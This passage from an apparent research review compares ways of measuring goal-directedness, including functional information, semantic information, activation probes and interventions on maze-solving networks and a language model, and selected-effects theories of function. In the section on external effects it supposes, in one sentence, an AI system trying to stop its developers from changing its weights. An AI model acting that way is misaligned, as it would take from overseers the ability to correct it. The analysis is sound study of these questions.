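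If we plot the number of bits against how strict the tolerance is, functional information is the height of the curve and the local learning coefficient is its slope. For Pythia, Scherlis and Belrose found a slope close to half the number of weights, the largest possible value for the coefficient. Studies of the coefficient itself find lower values. Scherlis and Belrose suspect the difference comes from their use of KL divergence instead of loss, or from the weighting by starting probabilities. With the slope they found, tightening the limit from 0.01 to 0.005 nats would add about 15 million bits, only about one per cent of the total.

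The coefficient has some experimental support as a measure of complexity. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of Pythia models to fewer and fewer permitted values until the loss had risen by a fixed amount. Over a large part of training, the number of values a model needed increased linearly with its estimated coefficient. The largest model had 6.9 billion weights, so the coefficient can be estimated for networks far bigger than Pythia 31M. However, Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates are sensitive to the method's settings and probably differ from the true values.

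### What raises and lowers the score

Pythia 31M only predicts text, so we would ordinarily say it has little or no goal-directedness. But its estimated score is over a billion bits, and even a tenth of that would be millions of times the 16.6 bits of a five-notch key. A larger text predictor would presumably score higher. If these bits measured goal-directedness, a language model would be highly goal-directed before anyone trained it to act.

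A network that has learned the wrong thing can also have more functional information than one that has learned the right thing. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with an extra incentive to do badly on a set of images outside its normal training set. It still did well on the normal training images, but it generalised worse than an ordinary classifier. The region of weights that behaved like it was also smaller, so it had more bits. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found the same effect when they added wrongly labelled images to the training data, in most cases even when the additions amounted to only about 3 per cent.

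Fan and colleagues found that good learning also shrinks the region. On two standard image datasets, networks trained on more correctly labelled images generalised much better than networks trained on few, and they occupied smaller regions even when the comparison used only the few images that both had seen. The number of bits seems to increase with whatever a network has learned, whether or not it is correct.

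The score of a behaviour can also depend on the starting distribution of the network's weights, even when the behaviour stays the same. Consider a network with two weights, w and b, that steers the mouse. Its input s is +1 if the cheese is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The network calculates ws + b, and the mouse goes right if the result is positive and left otherwise. It reaches the cheese on both sides only if w is larger than the absolute value of b. If both weights start from the same bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, this happens with probability ¼, so always getting the cheese scores 2 bits. If the starting values of b are spread twice as widely, the probability falls to about 0.148 and the score rises to 2.76 bits. If b always starts at zero, which a programmer might reasonably choose, the score is 1 bit.

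This dependence is not always serious. Mingard and colleagues report that, for a common type of network, reasonable changes to the distribution of starting weights have little effect on how probable each function is. The mouse example shows one possible reason, since doubling the spread of both weights would leave the mouse's score unchanged. But doubling all the weights usually changes a language model's probabilities, even though it doesn't change the mouse's choice between left and right. A definition based on weights would need at least a standard distribution for each architecture.

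### Counting policies

Counting policies removes some of these problems. Two networks that behave identically count as one configuration, so it no longer matters how their units are ordered or how the programmer chose their starting weights. But we then have to decide which policies are possible and how probable each one is.

Suppose the function is to get the cheese at least 80 per cent of the time. If policies are deterministic, the mouse has only four: go towards the cheese, go away from it, always go left, or always go right. Only the first meets the 80 per cent threshold, so the fraction is ¼ and the functional information is 2 bits. The original mouse, which goes towards the cheese eight times in ten, isn't in this set because its moves are partly random. To include it, we need the policies used earlier, which are probabilities of moving towards the cheese. With those, the mouse's functional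 information was about 2.3 bits using one probability for both sides and about 3.6 bits using a separate probability for each.

The differences grow with the standard of performance:

| Possible policies | At least 50% | At least 80% | At least 99% | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four deterministic policies | 0.42 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| One probability for both sides | 1 bit | 2.32 bits | 6.64 bits | infinite |
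| A separate probability for each side | 1 bit | 3.64 bits | 12.29 bits | infinite |

A perfect mouse scores 2 bits among the deterministic policies. Its score is infinite in the other two cases, because a single exact value has probability zero when every value in a range is equally likely. The infinity comes from the choice of reference distribution, not from unlimited goal-directedness in the mouse. By contrast, the measure of MacDermott and colleagues is at most one bit for a single choice between two moves.

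Irrelevant details of the surroundings can change the score too. Suppose the mouse can also see a lamp that is on half the time, wherever the cheese is. There are now four situations and 16 deterministic policies. A policy that goes the wrong way in one situation succeeds 75 per cent of the time, so only one policy in 16 reaches 80 per cent. A mouse that ignores the lamp and always gets the cheese now has 4 bits instead of 2. A language model's inputs contain a vast number of such details, and someone has to decide which of them create separate situations.

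Choosing a network's weights at random gives a less arbitrary reference distribution for policies. Mingard and colleagues define the probability of a function as the chance that a network with random weights computes it, and they find that simple functions are much more probable than complicated ones. For the two-weight mouse with equal spreads, each of the four deterministic policies has probability ¼, which gives the same 2 bits as before. But the score again depends on the architecture and the starting weights, as the scores of 1 and 2.76 bits for the same behaviour show.

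### The triviality objection

Even an agreed reference distribution would leave a more basic problem, because functional information places no limit on which functions count. The objection runs as follows:

1. Functional information has a value for any function that ranks configurations from worst to best.
2. For any network A, "behave exactly like A" is such a function, because networks can rank higher the more closely their behaviour matches A's.
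3. No network matches A better than A itself.
4. A therefore has the highest possible functional information for this function, and the number is large if few networks behave like A.
5. If a large number of bits for some function were enough for goal-directedness, any network with sufficiently unusual behaviour would be highly goal-directed.

The conclusion is unacceptable, since it would apply to a network that had memorised coin flips. But the steps that lead to it are hard to dispute, because the definition allows any ranking and no network can differ less from A than A itself does. Scherlis and Belrose measured almost exactly this for Pythia, so the function is not just a philosopher's invention. The function has the same form as the utility function that assigns 1 to whatever a system did and 0 to everything else.

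This can badly distort a comparison, as the mouse example shows. Suppose a second mouse moves towards the cheese only 30 per cent of the time, for no particular reason. If each policy uses one probability for both sides, 2 per cent of policies come within one percentage point of this behaviour, so the mouse has 5.6 bits of functional information for behaving this way. The mouse that gets the cheese eight times in ten has only 2.32 bits for getting it that often.

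Pakman and colleagues find a similar weakness in the theory that networks generalise well because the solutions that generalise fill most of the available space. They argue that, as a basic explanation, this is "either tautological or ill-defined", because what counts as generalising well depends on the examples used to judge it. The training set alone doesn't determine what counts, just as a network's weights don't determine which function to measure.

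A natural reply is that only effects in the outside world may count as functions. Getting cheese would then count, but matching a pattern of behaviour would not. This fits MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which is zero for an outcome that a system can't affect. Functional information is also zero when no configuration can affect the outcome, because all configurations then do equally well.

But behaviour leaves traces in the outside world. We can specify the function as "leave 70 per cent of the cheese uneaten" instead of "move towards the cheese 30 per cent of the time", and the aimless mouse again has 5.6 bits of functional information. Similarly, a text predictor's output appears on a screen, so "make this text appear on the screen" is an outside effect that describes its behaviour exactly.

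We might therefore also require the effect to be broad, meaning that many different behaviours could bring it about. This rules out exact transcripts but still admits accidental effects. For example, a faulty language model connected to a printer might print nothing but the letter W. It would use more ink than almost any other network, so it would have high functional information for emptying the ink cartridge, which is a broad effect in the outside world that the model doesn't pursue. A key also passes the test, because opening a door is a broad outside effect, yet the key has no goal.

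The restriction may also exclude real goals. An AI system might try to stop its developers from changing its weights, which would be a goal that concerns the system itself. We could count the computer that stores the weights as part of the outside world, but that would leave very little inside the system. The difference between cheese and used ink must lie in how the effect is related to the system rather than where it occurs. For example, it might depend on whether the system would adjust its behaviour to bring the effect about, or whether the effect explains the system's behaviour. Functional information measures neither relation, because it depends only on how well each configuration performs and how probable each one is.

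## Information that a system uses to survive or to reach a goal

A mouse that seeks cheese would turn the other way if the cheese were on the other side, whereas a faulty language model that prints only the letter W would use up the ink whatever its input. Functional information does not distinguish these cases. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's 2018 theory can, because it compares how a system fares with and without its information about its surroundings.

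### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert divide the world into a system and its environment. A joint probability distribution gives the chance of each combination of their starting states, so it includes any correlation between them, such as the match between a bird's memory and the places where it hid its food. The two then interact for a time τ, which the researcher chooses.

The next step is to score how far the system still exists at the end. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this score viability and set it equal to the negative of the system's Shannon entropy:

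V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at time τ. Entropy is low when a few states have most of the probability, and high when many states share it. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of an organism's atoms are alive. By one estimate that Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite, the fraction for the bacterium *E. coli* is about 1 in 2^46,000,000, or 46 million bits of functional information for being alive. The estimate for the small language model Pythia 31M was about 26 times higher. When entropy is high, hardly any of the probability can fall on the living arrangements, so an organism can't survive without keeping its entropy low. But low entropy doesn't guarantee survival. A human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could in principle keep the same score while turning into something else.

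The researcher then scrambles the correlations and runs the process again. Scrambling replaces the joint distribution of starting states with the product of the two separate distributions:

p(x₀, y₀) → p(x₀) p(y₀)

The effect is like shuffling the systems among the environments. Each state of the system and each state of the environment is as common as before, but the two no longer match. The loss of viability is the value of the information:

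ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Suppose the systems are rocks lying in fields, and τ is a year. Swapping the rocks between fields hardly changes how many crumble to dust, so the value of their information is close to zero. The value is also low for hurricanes over the Caribbean in summer, with τ set at an hour. A hurricane needs energy to flow constantly from warm water to cold air, but it does about as well over any other warm ocean under a cool atmosphere. The value is higher for food-caching birds, because more of them die within the year if their memories no longer match the forest around them. Information therefore has value when a system's survival depends on knowing something particular about its surroundings, and it isn't enough to need energy from them, as the hurricane does.

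The value doesn't measure how much of the information was needed. A system might have 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings, but only the bit that specifies which of two places contains food affects its survival. To separate this bit from the rest, Kolchinsky and Wolpert partially scramble the correlations by merging states of the environment so that the system can't tell them apart. They look for the partial scrambling that removes the most information without changing the final viability. The amount of information that remains is the amount of semantic information, which is one bit in this example.

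In a worked example, a simulated agent starts in the middle of a row of five locations. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent initially has exact information about the food's location, which is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The agent moves towards the food and eats once it is within one location of it. If it goes without food for too long, it enters a high-entropy state that represents death. When the food is in one of the three middle locations, the agent can eat immediately, so it doesn't need information about which of the three it is. It only needs to distinguish between the far left, the middle three and the far right, which have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. That takes 1.37 bits, about 60 per cent of the agent's initial information.

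After five steps, the value of the same information is about 22.1 bits. This is the extra entropy that the agent would have without any knowledge of where the food is, whereas the 1.37 bits measure the knowledge itself. The value can also be negative, as in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example of a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it. The amount of semantic information is never negative, because it includes any information that affects viability, for better or worse.

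The information discussed so far is present from the start, but a normal bacterium also takes in new information as it swims. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure this new information separately, as observed semantic information, by scrambling the environment's influence on the system at each step while leaving the starting states unchanged.

### The choice of survival

Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose survival because they wanted a purpose that belongs to the system itself. They reject goals that a scientist assigns from outside, because the information would then have meaning for the scientist. They also reject goals based on a system's history. Philosophers often discuss a frog that snaps at small black spots. On a historical account, the spots carry information about flies because such spots were usually flies, and the frog's ancestors benefited from eating them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that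 this approach covers only systems that have undergone natural selection, so it is unclear how to apply it to non-living systems, the simple precursors of cells, or organisms designed in a laboratory. They also want a theory that depends on how a system works now, whatever its origin.

The first objection has less force for neural networks, since training resembles selection in some ways. The second is an aim that they don't argue for and don't fully achieve. The network whose weights came from a random-number generator responds to every input exactly as its trained twin does, so the two should score the same for information taken in while running. Stored information is harder to settle, because a correlation exists only across many cases. In a large collection of randomly generated networks, the weights would match facts about the world no better than chance, while in a collection of trained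 networks they would match well. The researcher has to decide which collection the network belongs to, and its history is the obvious basis for deciding.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also admit that the scientist chooses the viability function, but they give three reasons why this is better than choosing a utility function. First, viability is defined for any physical system, including a city or a galaxy. Second, a system must continue to exist to reach almost any other goal. Third, it may one day be possible to derive the viability function objectively, for example from the states towards which the system and its environment tend. The first reason is weak, because mass is also defined for every physical system, and that does not make mass a goal. The second supports treating survival as a means to most ends, not as the end itself. An AI agent instructed to finish a job and then delete itself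 would have to stop existing to reach its goal. The third depends on a derivation that does not exist yet.

The analyst can also choose the system's boundary, the timescale and the starting distribution, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing whichever ones give the most semantic information. They also suggest defining autonomous agency so that a system with more semantic information is more of an agent, but they leave open which of their several measures to use.

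### The measure applied to a network

By this standard, a trained network resembles the rock. A file of weights lasts equally long on a disk whether or not its contents match the world, so the value of its information is close to zero. Running the network makes little difference. In the grid experiment described earlier, the computer continues to exist whether or not the language model reaches its square.

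A longer timescale can reverse the result. Developers keep copies of useful networks and delete useless ones, so over several years a network's knowledge may help its weights to persist. But publishers also reprint accurate encyclopaedias and let inaccurate ones go out of print. If this kind of persistence counted, an encyclopaedia would have a great deal of semantic information, though it pursues no goal. The measure also scores the heart above the thermostat, although we would ordinarily say that only the thermostat has a goal. The thermostat scores about zero because it lasts just as long if its readings are unrelated to the room's temperature. The heart scores higher because, if it stopped responding to the body's demands, it might kill the body and itself.

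An obvious fix is to replace viability with a score for the task, such as the probability that the mouse gets the cheese. The original mouse scores 0.8. If we scramble the link between what it sees and where the cheese is, it scores 0.5, so the information raises its score by 0.3. The amount of information depends on why the mouse makes mistakes. If it sees perfectly but moves erratically, it has one bit and needs all of it. If it always follows its eyes but they are right only 80 per cent of the time, it has only 0.28 bits and makes full use of them. These two mice behave identically, but a measure of goal-directedness should distinguish a mouse that pursues the cheese unreliably from one that has poor eyesight.

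The task-based version has other advantages over functional information. When we added a lamp that had nothing to do with the cheese, the mouse's functional information doubled from 2 bits to 4. Its semantic information stays at one bit, because the mouse does just as well when the states "lamp on" and "lamp off" are merged. The model that prints only W has zero semantic information for emptying the ink cartridge, since it uses no information to do so. The key has 16.6 bits of stored semantic information for opening the door, the same number as before, because its notches match its lock, and if we shuffled the keys among 100,000 different locks, almost no doors would open. But it has no observed semantic information, because, unlike a thermostat, it takes in no new information as it works.

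The amount of semantic information alone still can't show which way a system is steering. A mouse that always runs away from cheese it can see has one bit of semantic information, and so does a mouse that always runs towards it. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, establish the general point for a simple task in which a controller has to respond to unpredictable challenges. Success requires some information to pass through the controller if different challenges need different responses and the challenge can't affect the output by any other route. But they also construct controllers with identical information profiles and opposite results. An everyday example would be a thermostat wired backwards, which responds to the temperature as reliably as a normal one but makes a hot room hotter.

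The repair also fails to exclude systems that use information without pursuing a goal. A text predictor uses a great deal of a passage to predict the next word, so it has a large amount of observed semantic information for predicting accurately. The triviality objection also still applies in a narrower form. If a system is scored on how closely it matches its own actual behaviour, then all the information that affects its behaviour counts as semantic. This excludes stones and the W-printing model, whose behaviour doesn't vary with their surroundings, but it includes everything that responds to an input. The task score comes from outside, as the utility function did, and nothing in the calculation favours one score over another.

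### Whether only self-maintaining systems have goals

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, want to exclude an observer's choice of score. They point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. If an observer may call any state that a system settles into or returns to a goal, the concept no longer separates standards that arise within a system from standards that a user imposes. A thermostat gets its function from a designer or user, whereas a cell makes the enzymes and membranes that keep it going and allow it to make more of them.

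López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish four conditions that other writers often conflate. A system is autonomous if it itself regenerates the structures it depends on. It is goal-directed if its maintenance is biased towards keeping it viable. Agency adds anticipation, so that the system adjusts how it interacts with its environment based on possible futures. Open-endedness is the ability to change what the system's viability will consist of in future. They don't treat the four as stages that every system passes through in order, and they deny that an internal purpose alone is enough to distinguish every organism from every possible machine.

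On this view, current neural networks don't have goals of their own, because people make the chips, supply the electricity and copy the weights. This is a reasonable way to decide whose goal a system is pursuing, but it is little help in measuring goal-directedness, which here means how strongly a system's behaviour is organised to bring something about. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent steered competently towards the wrong object without maintaining itself in any way, and a much more capable system might do the same with more serious consequences.

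Another way to look past behaviour is to examine a system's structure. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) compares two artificial organisms controlled by small networks that evolved in the same simple environment. Signals in one network pass only from input to output, while some elements of the other constrain one another. The organisms are equally fit, but only the second, integrated network forms what Albantakis considers a causally autonomous entity. Albantakis concludes that whether goals are meaningful for a system depends on what the system is rather than what it does. This criterion has a drawback for forecasting behaviour, because a system that meets it and one that doesn't can do equally well.

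Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look at how a system transforms its inputs. They describe three classes:

- A Class I system has no memory and only scales its input. Its output is R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t), where I is the input, α is a gain that doesn't depend on the input, and ε is random error.
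- A Class II system can have internal states and can change the input in ways that nobody could reverse, but by a fixed rule 𝒯, so that R(t) = 𝒯[I(t)] + ε(t).
- A Class III system changes its own rule as a result of its earlier activity.

Kagan and colleagues propose that a system must be Class III to be an agent, but they don't claim that this is sufficient or commit to a full definition of agency.

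The boundaries between the classes are less clear than they look in the equations. Kagan and colleagues put the classical on/off thermostat in Class I, but they list "bang-bang" thermostats, another name for the same kind, in Class II. Class II seems to fit better, because nobody could recover the exact temperature from a switch that is only on or off. Whether a system belongs in Class II or Class III also depends on how we describe it. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but earlier text in a conversation changes how the model responds to later text. We can call this a changing rule, or a fixed rule applied to a growing text. The same is true of any system that adapts by a fixed procedure. If we count the numbers that set its current rule as part of its internal state, the larger rule that updates them never changes.

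The test also gives awkward results if we apply it to goal-directedness instead of agency. A maze agent with fixed weights and no memory would fail even though it heads reliably for the gem, while a spam filter that retrains itself on each day's mail would pass.

### Reading goals from a network's activations

A thermostat stores its goal in its dial, in the plain sense that turning the dial changes the temperature at which the room settles. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, is about finding such stores in other systems, from simple dynamical systems to organisms and language models. It proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish the mere appearance of goals from mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". It also outlines a research programme for measuring, locating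 and controlling goal representations in AI systems.

Most experiments so far have started with probes. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness in general, without naming a goal. They compare two ways of drawing a policy at random. One is to draw from all policies with equal probability. The other is to draw a reward function at random and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first:

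G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

The base-2 logarithm of G would be a number of bits relative to a distribution of purposes instead of a single purpose. If each method is equally likely to have been used, G also equals *q*/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that the policy came from the second method. A classifier can learn to estimate *q* from examples. In a stronger version, the second method uses sparse rewards. These are close to zero for most outcomes, so they should favour policies that look far ahead.

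In decision problems with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue for the classifier was whether a policy ever stayed in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed stayed in the same state less often and could reach more states. This makes sense because a policy that stays in one state rarely earns much reward.

For language models, Xu and Rivera had to use a looser substitute. They further trained copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in the text, and others from only one or ten random tokens. They then trained a classifier to identify the kind of training from a model's activations. When they tested it on models trained with a different set of maths problems, it still put the three kinds in the right order, with the ten-token models in the middle. The kind of training therefore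 leaves a recognisable trace, but there is little reason to think that the trace is goal-directedness, because learning from one random token in a solution doesn't obviously teach a model to plan ahead. Xu and Rivera describe the evidence as preliminary.

Arghal and colleagues looked for more specific information in GPT-OSS-20B. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from completely open to dense mazes. The model ran ten times on each of ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and density, for a total of 3,000 runs. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent on open grids to 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes.

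The probe that reconstructed the model's internal map was a small neural network with a hidden layer. Arghal and colleagues also tried a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, but it identified fewer than 40 per cent of the cells. The neural network probe placed the agent and the goal less than two steps from their true positions on average, but it was worse at finding walls. They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't build a plan from its own earlier guesses. Using activations from before the model had reasoned about the grid, the decoder got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. Using activations from after the reasoning, it got 66.5 per cent. Its best result for the first five moves together was 7.3 per cent, from activations recorded before the reasoning, against about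 0.1 per cent for guessing. During the reasoning, the accuracy of the reconstructed map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, as if the model kept less information about the grid once it had chosen a move.

The reconstructed map may not be exactly what guided the model. If it were, the model's moves should fit that map better than the real grid. Averaged over the five grid sizes, however, 86.9 per cent of the moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap to using only the single most likely position for the agent and for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the moves fit the reconstructed map better than the real grid. This improvement is partly automatic, because allowing more positions makes more moves count as correct.

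Rajcic and Søgaard trained a different kind of probe to identify, from a network's raw weights, which of two tasks it had learned. They used up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each trained on one task. Both tasks were to separate points from two clouds, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed between tasks. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode their goals directly, because so many different settings of the weights can serve the same goal.

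The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The weights of a linear network completely determine the line it draws between the two clouds, and we could usually tell which task it had learned by running it on points from both. The information must therefore be in the weights, even though the probes failed to extract it. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that this failure may be due to the type of probe. Sorting points into two groups is also a doubtful example of having a goal. The experiment does show that a probe that compares the weights of many separate networks may find nothing even when every network has learned its task. Arghal and colleagues faced an easier problem, because they read the activations of a single network.

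### Changing the information instead of reading it

A successful probe shows that activations carry information in the sense of correlation, as a tree's rings do about its age. A network might carry information about a goal's position without that information affecting what the network does. A powerful probe may also compute a property that the network never computes. To find out whether the network uses the information, we have to change that information in the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes. This applies Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling inside the network and measures the effect on the network's actions instead of on a system's survival.

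Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did this with another of Langosco and colleagues' networks. It has 3.5 million weights and learned to find cheese that was always in or near the top right-hand corner of a maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes separate. They used three distances, such as that between the cheese and the corner, to predict whether the network would reach the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting that it would. The network was more likely to go for nearby cheese, so neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner" describes its behaviour completely.

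About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a grid of 16 × 16 numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found eleven with high values at the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those eleven with activations from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the network's preferred move at the point where the routes separate changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11 per cent. The difference shows that the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, and the 11 per cent shows that they also carry something else that affects its moves. Cheese in two different places can call for the same move, so the move would not change in every maze even if the network located the cheese only through these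 channels.

Mini and colleagues could also redirect the network with a much smaller change, setting just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage to a high value. The network then often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the altered activation. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the typical probability of each step along the direct route to the chosen square was 0.647, compared with 0.695 when they altered all eleven channels. Putting real cheese on the square worked better still, so the network must have other mechanisms for tracking cheese that they didn't find. The method was also less effective for squares far from the route to the top right-hand corner.

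The same kind of experiment had mixed results in GPT-OSS-20B. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of grids in which the agent or the goal was in a different place, so that no move was optimal in both. When they copied activations from one grid's run into the other's at one of three layers, the model's move didn't change in any of 456 attempts. The move changed when they copied the activations in every layer, either at the text describing the grid or just before the model answered. As a control, they copied activations between grids with the same optimal move, and the model's move stayed the same in all 144 attempts.

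The model may still use the information that the probes found, despite the 456 failures. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a system may have several redundant sources of semantic information, any one of which is enough. Scrambling one source then makes no difference, although scrambling all of them would make the system fail. Arghal and colleagues similarly suggest that the information is spread over many layers. We also learn little from the successful changes about where or how the model represents its goal, because copying every layer's activations at the text of the grid is nearly the same as showing the model the other grid. We know of particular activations that steer the maze network, but we have no clear evidence yet that the readable map in the language model guides its moves.

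Even a successful intervention may not determine what the goal is. A mouse that feared cheese would need to keep track of its position, just as a mouse that wanted it would. The altered maze network went towards the marked place, which rules out avoidance, but the experiment can't determine what the mark stands for. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. If everything yellow in its mazes is cheese, moving the mark will redirect the mouse in the same way whether the mark means "cheese" or "yellow thing". To tell the two apart, we would have to put something yellow and inedible in the maze, or find out why the mouse came to follow the mark.

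## Biological function as the effect a trait was selected for

A system's history might show what its function is, just as finding out why the mouse came to follow the mark might show what the mark stands for. An observer can apply the formula for functional information to any function, including emptying an ink cartridge. If a system's past determined its function, the observer would have to discover that function instead of choosing it. Philosophers of biology have worked out this idea in detail for organs and instincts.

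### Why the heart's noise is not its function

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the difference lies in why hearts are there. Much of the later literature refines his idea, according to Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*. On Wright's analysis, the function of X is Z if and only if:

1. Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
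2. X is there because it does Z.

Pumping meets both conditions. The noise meets only the first, because animals don't have hearts because hearts thump.

Both clauses face counterexamples, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, so pumping is not a consequence of its being there. The first clause therefore implies that pumping isn't the heart's function and that the heart isn't malfunctioning. The second clause counts too many effects as functions. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go. He is still holding the pole because his grip conducts the current, so conducting electricity would be the function of his grip. Wright conceded the point and later required the consequence to be a "virtue", which in the case of natural selection means an adaptive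 effect.

Selected-effects theories drop the first clause and make the second one about the past. Ruth Millikan published such a theory in 1984, and *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defends it. Roughly, a thing has the proper function F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F and it exists partly because they did. A thing can also get a function from its producer, if the producer has the function F and normally achieves F by making things of that kind. A can opener built on an entirely new principle can therefore get a function from its inventor's intention to open cans, even if it has never opened one.

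*Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) gives a narrower definition, which covers the parts of organisms. An organ's proper function is to do what organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and that caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. Thumping isn't a function of the heart, because ancestral hearts thumped as they pumped blood but natural selection didn't favour them for thumping.

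These theories allow for malfunction because a heart gets its function from its history and keeps that function even when its present condition prevents it from performing it. Millikan points out that even the typical mating display could fail to attract a mate, though attracting one is its function. Several philosophers have restricted the theory to recent selection, because otherwise an emu's wings would still have the function of flight.

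Garson (2024) stresses in *Functions and Populations* that, on this view, a thing's function doesn't depend on anyone's values, goals or research interests. Functional information lacks this independence. No earlier language model survived or was copied because it used up ink, so emptying the cartridge is not the function of the faulty model that prints only W. Likewise, leaving 70 per cent of the cheese uneaten is not the function of the aimless mouse.

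### Synapses, rocks and populations

Millikan's and Neander's theories rely on copying, but neurons and synapses, the connections between neurons, go through something like selection without being copied. A developing brain grows more of both than it will keep, and some outlast others because of what they do. For example, synapses that fire in step with one another tend to survive, while others disappear.

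Garson holds that a trait can have a function without being copied. On his generalised selected effects theory, a trait's function is "an activity that historically caused its differential persistence or differential reproduction" in a population. "Differential" means that some members last longer, or leave more copies, than others. The theory also covers learning by trial and error, as when an infant discovers that a piercing cry brings its father and so keeps using it. His main argument is that the older theory's merit lies in explaining why traits exist and how they can malfunction, and the generalised theory explains both without arbitrarily requiring copying. A neural network's weights also change without having offspring, but whether training counts as selection is a separate question.

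The obvious objection is that this account seems to give functions to rocks. Soft rocks on a beach wear away and hard ones remain, so hardness has caused some rocks to outlast others, but nobody thinks that a rock malfunctions when it erodes. Garson first answered that the members of a population must affect one another's chances of lasting, which rocks scattered on a beach don't do. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks in the surf, where the hard ones grind down the soft. Garson added that each member must interact with many others, not only its neighbours, and his critics replied with rocks in a tumbler, where each rock does collide with many others.

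Peter Schulte suggested that the members of a population must compete, meaning that one harms another's chances by doing what improves its own. Rocks don't compete in this sense, because a hard rock that grinds a soft one gains nothing and wears itself down too. Garson thinks this condition is still too broad, since it would count an animal that fouls a pool while drinking as competing with the others that drink there. He now defines a population as a collection of individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects of persisting, surviving or reproducing because their use of common resources affects each other's ability to use them. Two mice racing for one food pellet qualify, and so do animals that help each other to reach water. Tumbling rocks don't, because they use no common resource.

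The revision may still attribute functions to things that lack them. Mark Bedau argued in 1991 that clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection. Crystals growing in the same water share a supply of dissolved minerals, so they seem to form a population in Garson's sense. Yet Garson says that a crystal that fails to split in two isn't malfunctioning.

### A duplicate without a history

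Swampman, the accidental duplicate of Donald Davidson, has a heart exactly like Davidson's, but on a selected-effects theory that heart has no function. Millikan accepts this. Even when such a duplicate scratches an itch, she writes, the scratching has no proper function, and none of the duplicate's parts can be defective because there is nothing they are supposed to do. She compares the case to fool's gold, which many competent speakers might mistake for gold even though looking like gold doesn't make something gold. Similarly, complex and useful organisation is only a sign of purpose, which consists in having the right history. She adds that in the actual world the sign is completely reliable.

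One weakness of the comparison is that a chemist can tell fool's gold from gold, whereas no test of behaviour could tell Swampman from Davidson, because they differ only in their pasts. If goal-directedness is supposed to help predict what a system will do, Swampman and Davidson should have the same amount. The online essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* takes a similar line about meaning. On its view, Swampman's thoughts would have meaning because we understand them well as optimised to match the world, much as a desire to win explains a chess grandmaster's moves. This criterion depends on what best explains the system now, rather than on its history.

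Millikan's claim that the sign is reliable holds for complicated systems, because nobody will ever come across an accidental copy of even a small language model. It fails for simple ones. One in four of the random two-weight networks steers the mouse to the cheese every time, as reliably as any trained network, but these random networks have no selected function.

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) implies that Swampman's heart does have a function. Cummins argues that natural functions explain what the larger system does, not why a part is there, so the heart's function is its contribution to circulating the blood. He imagines a block of stone that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and that local people have used as a sundial for centuries. The stone's function is to tell the time, though that isn't why it is there. Causal-role functions like these don't depend on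 history, so a network formed by chance has the same ones as an identical network produced by training.

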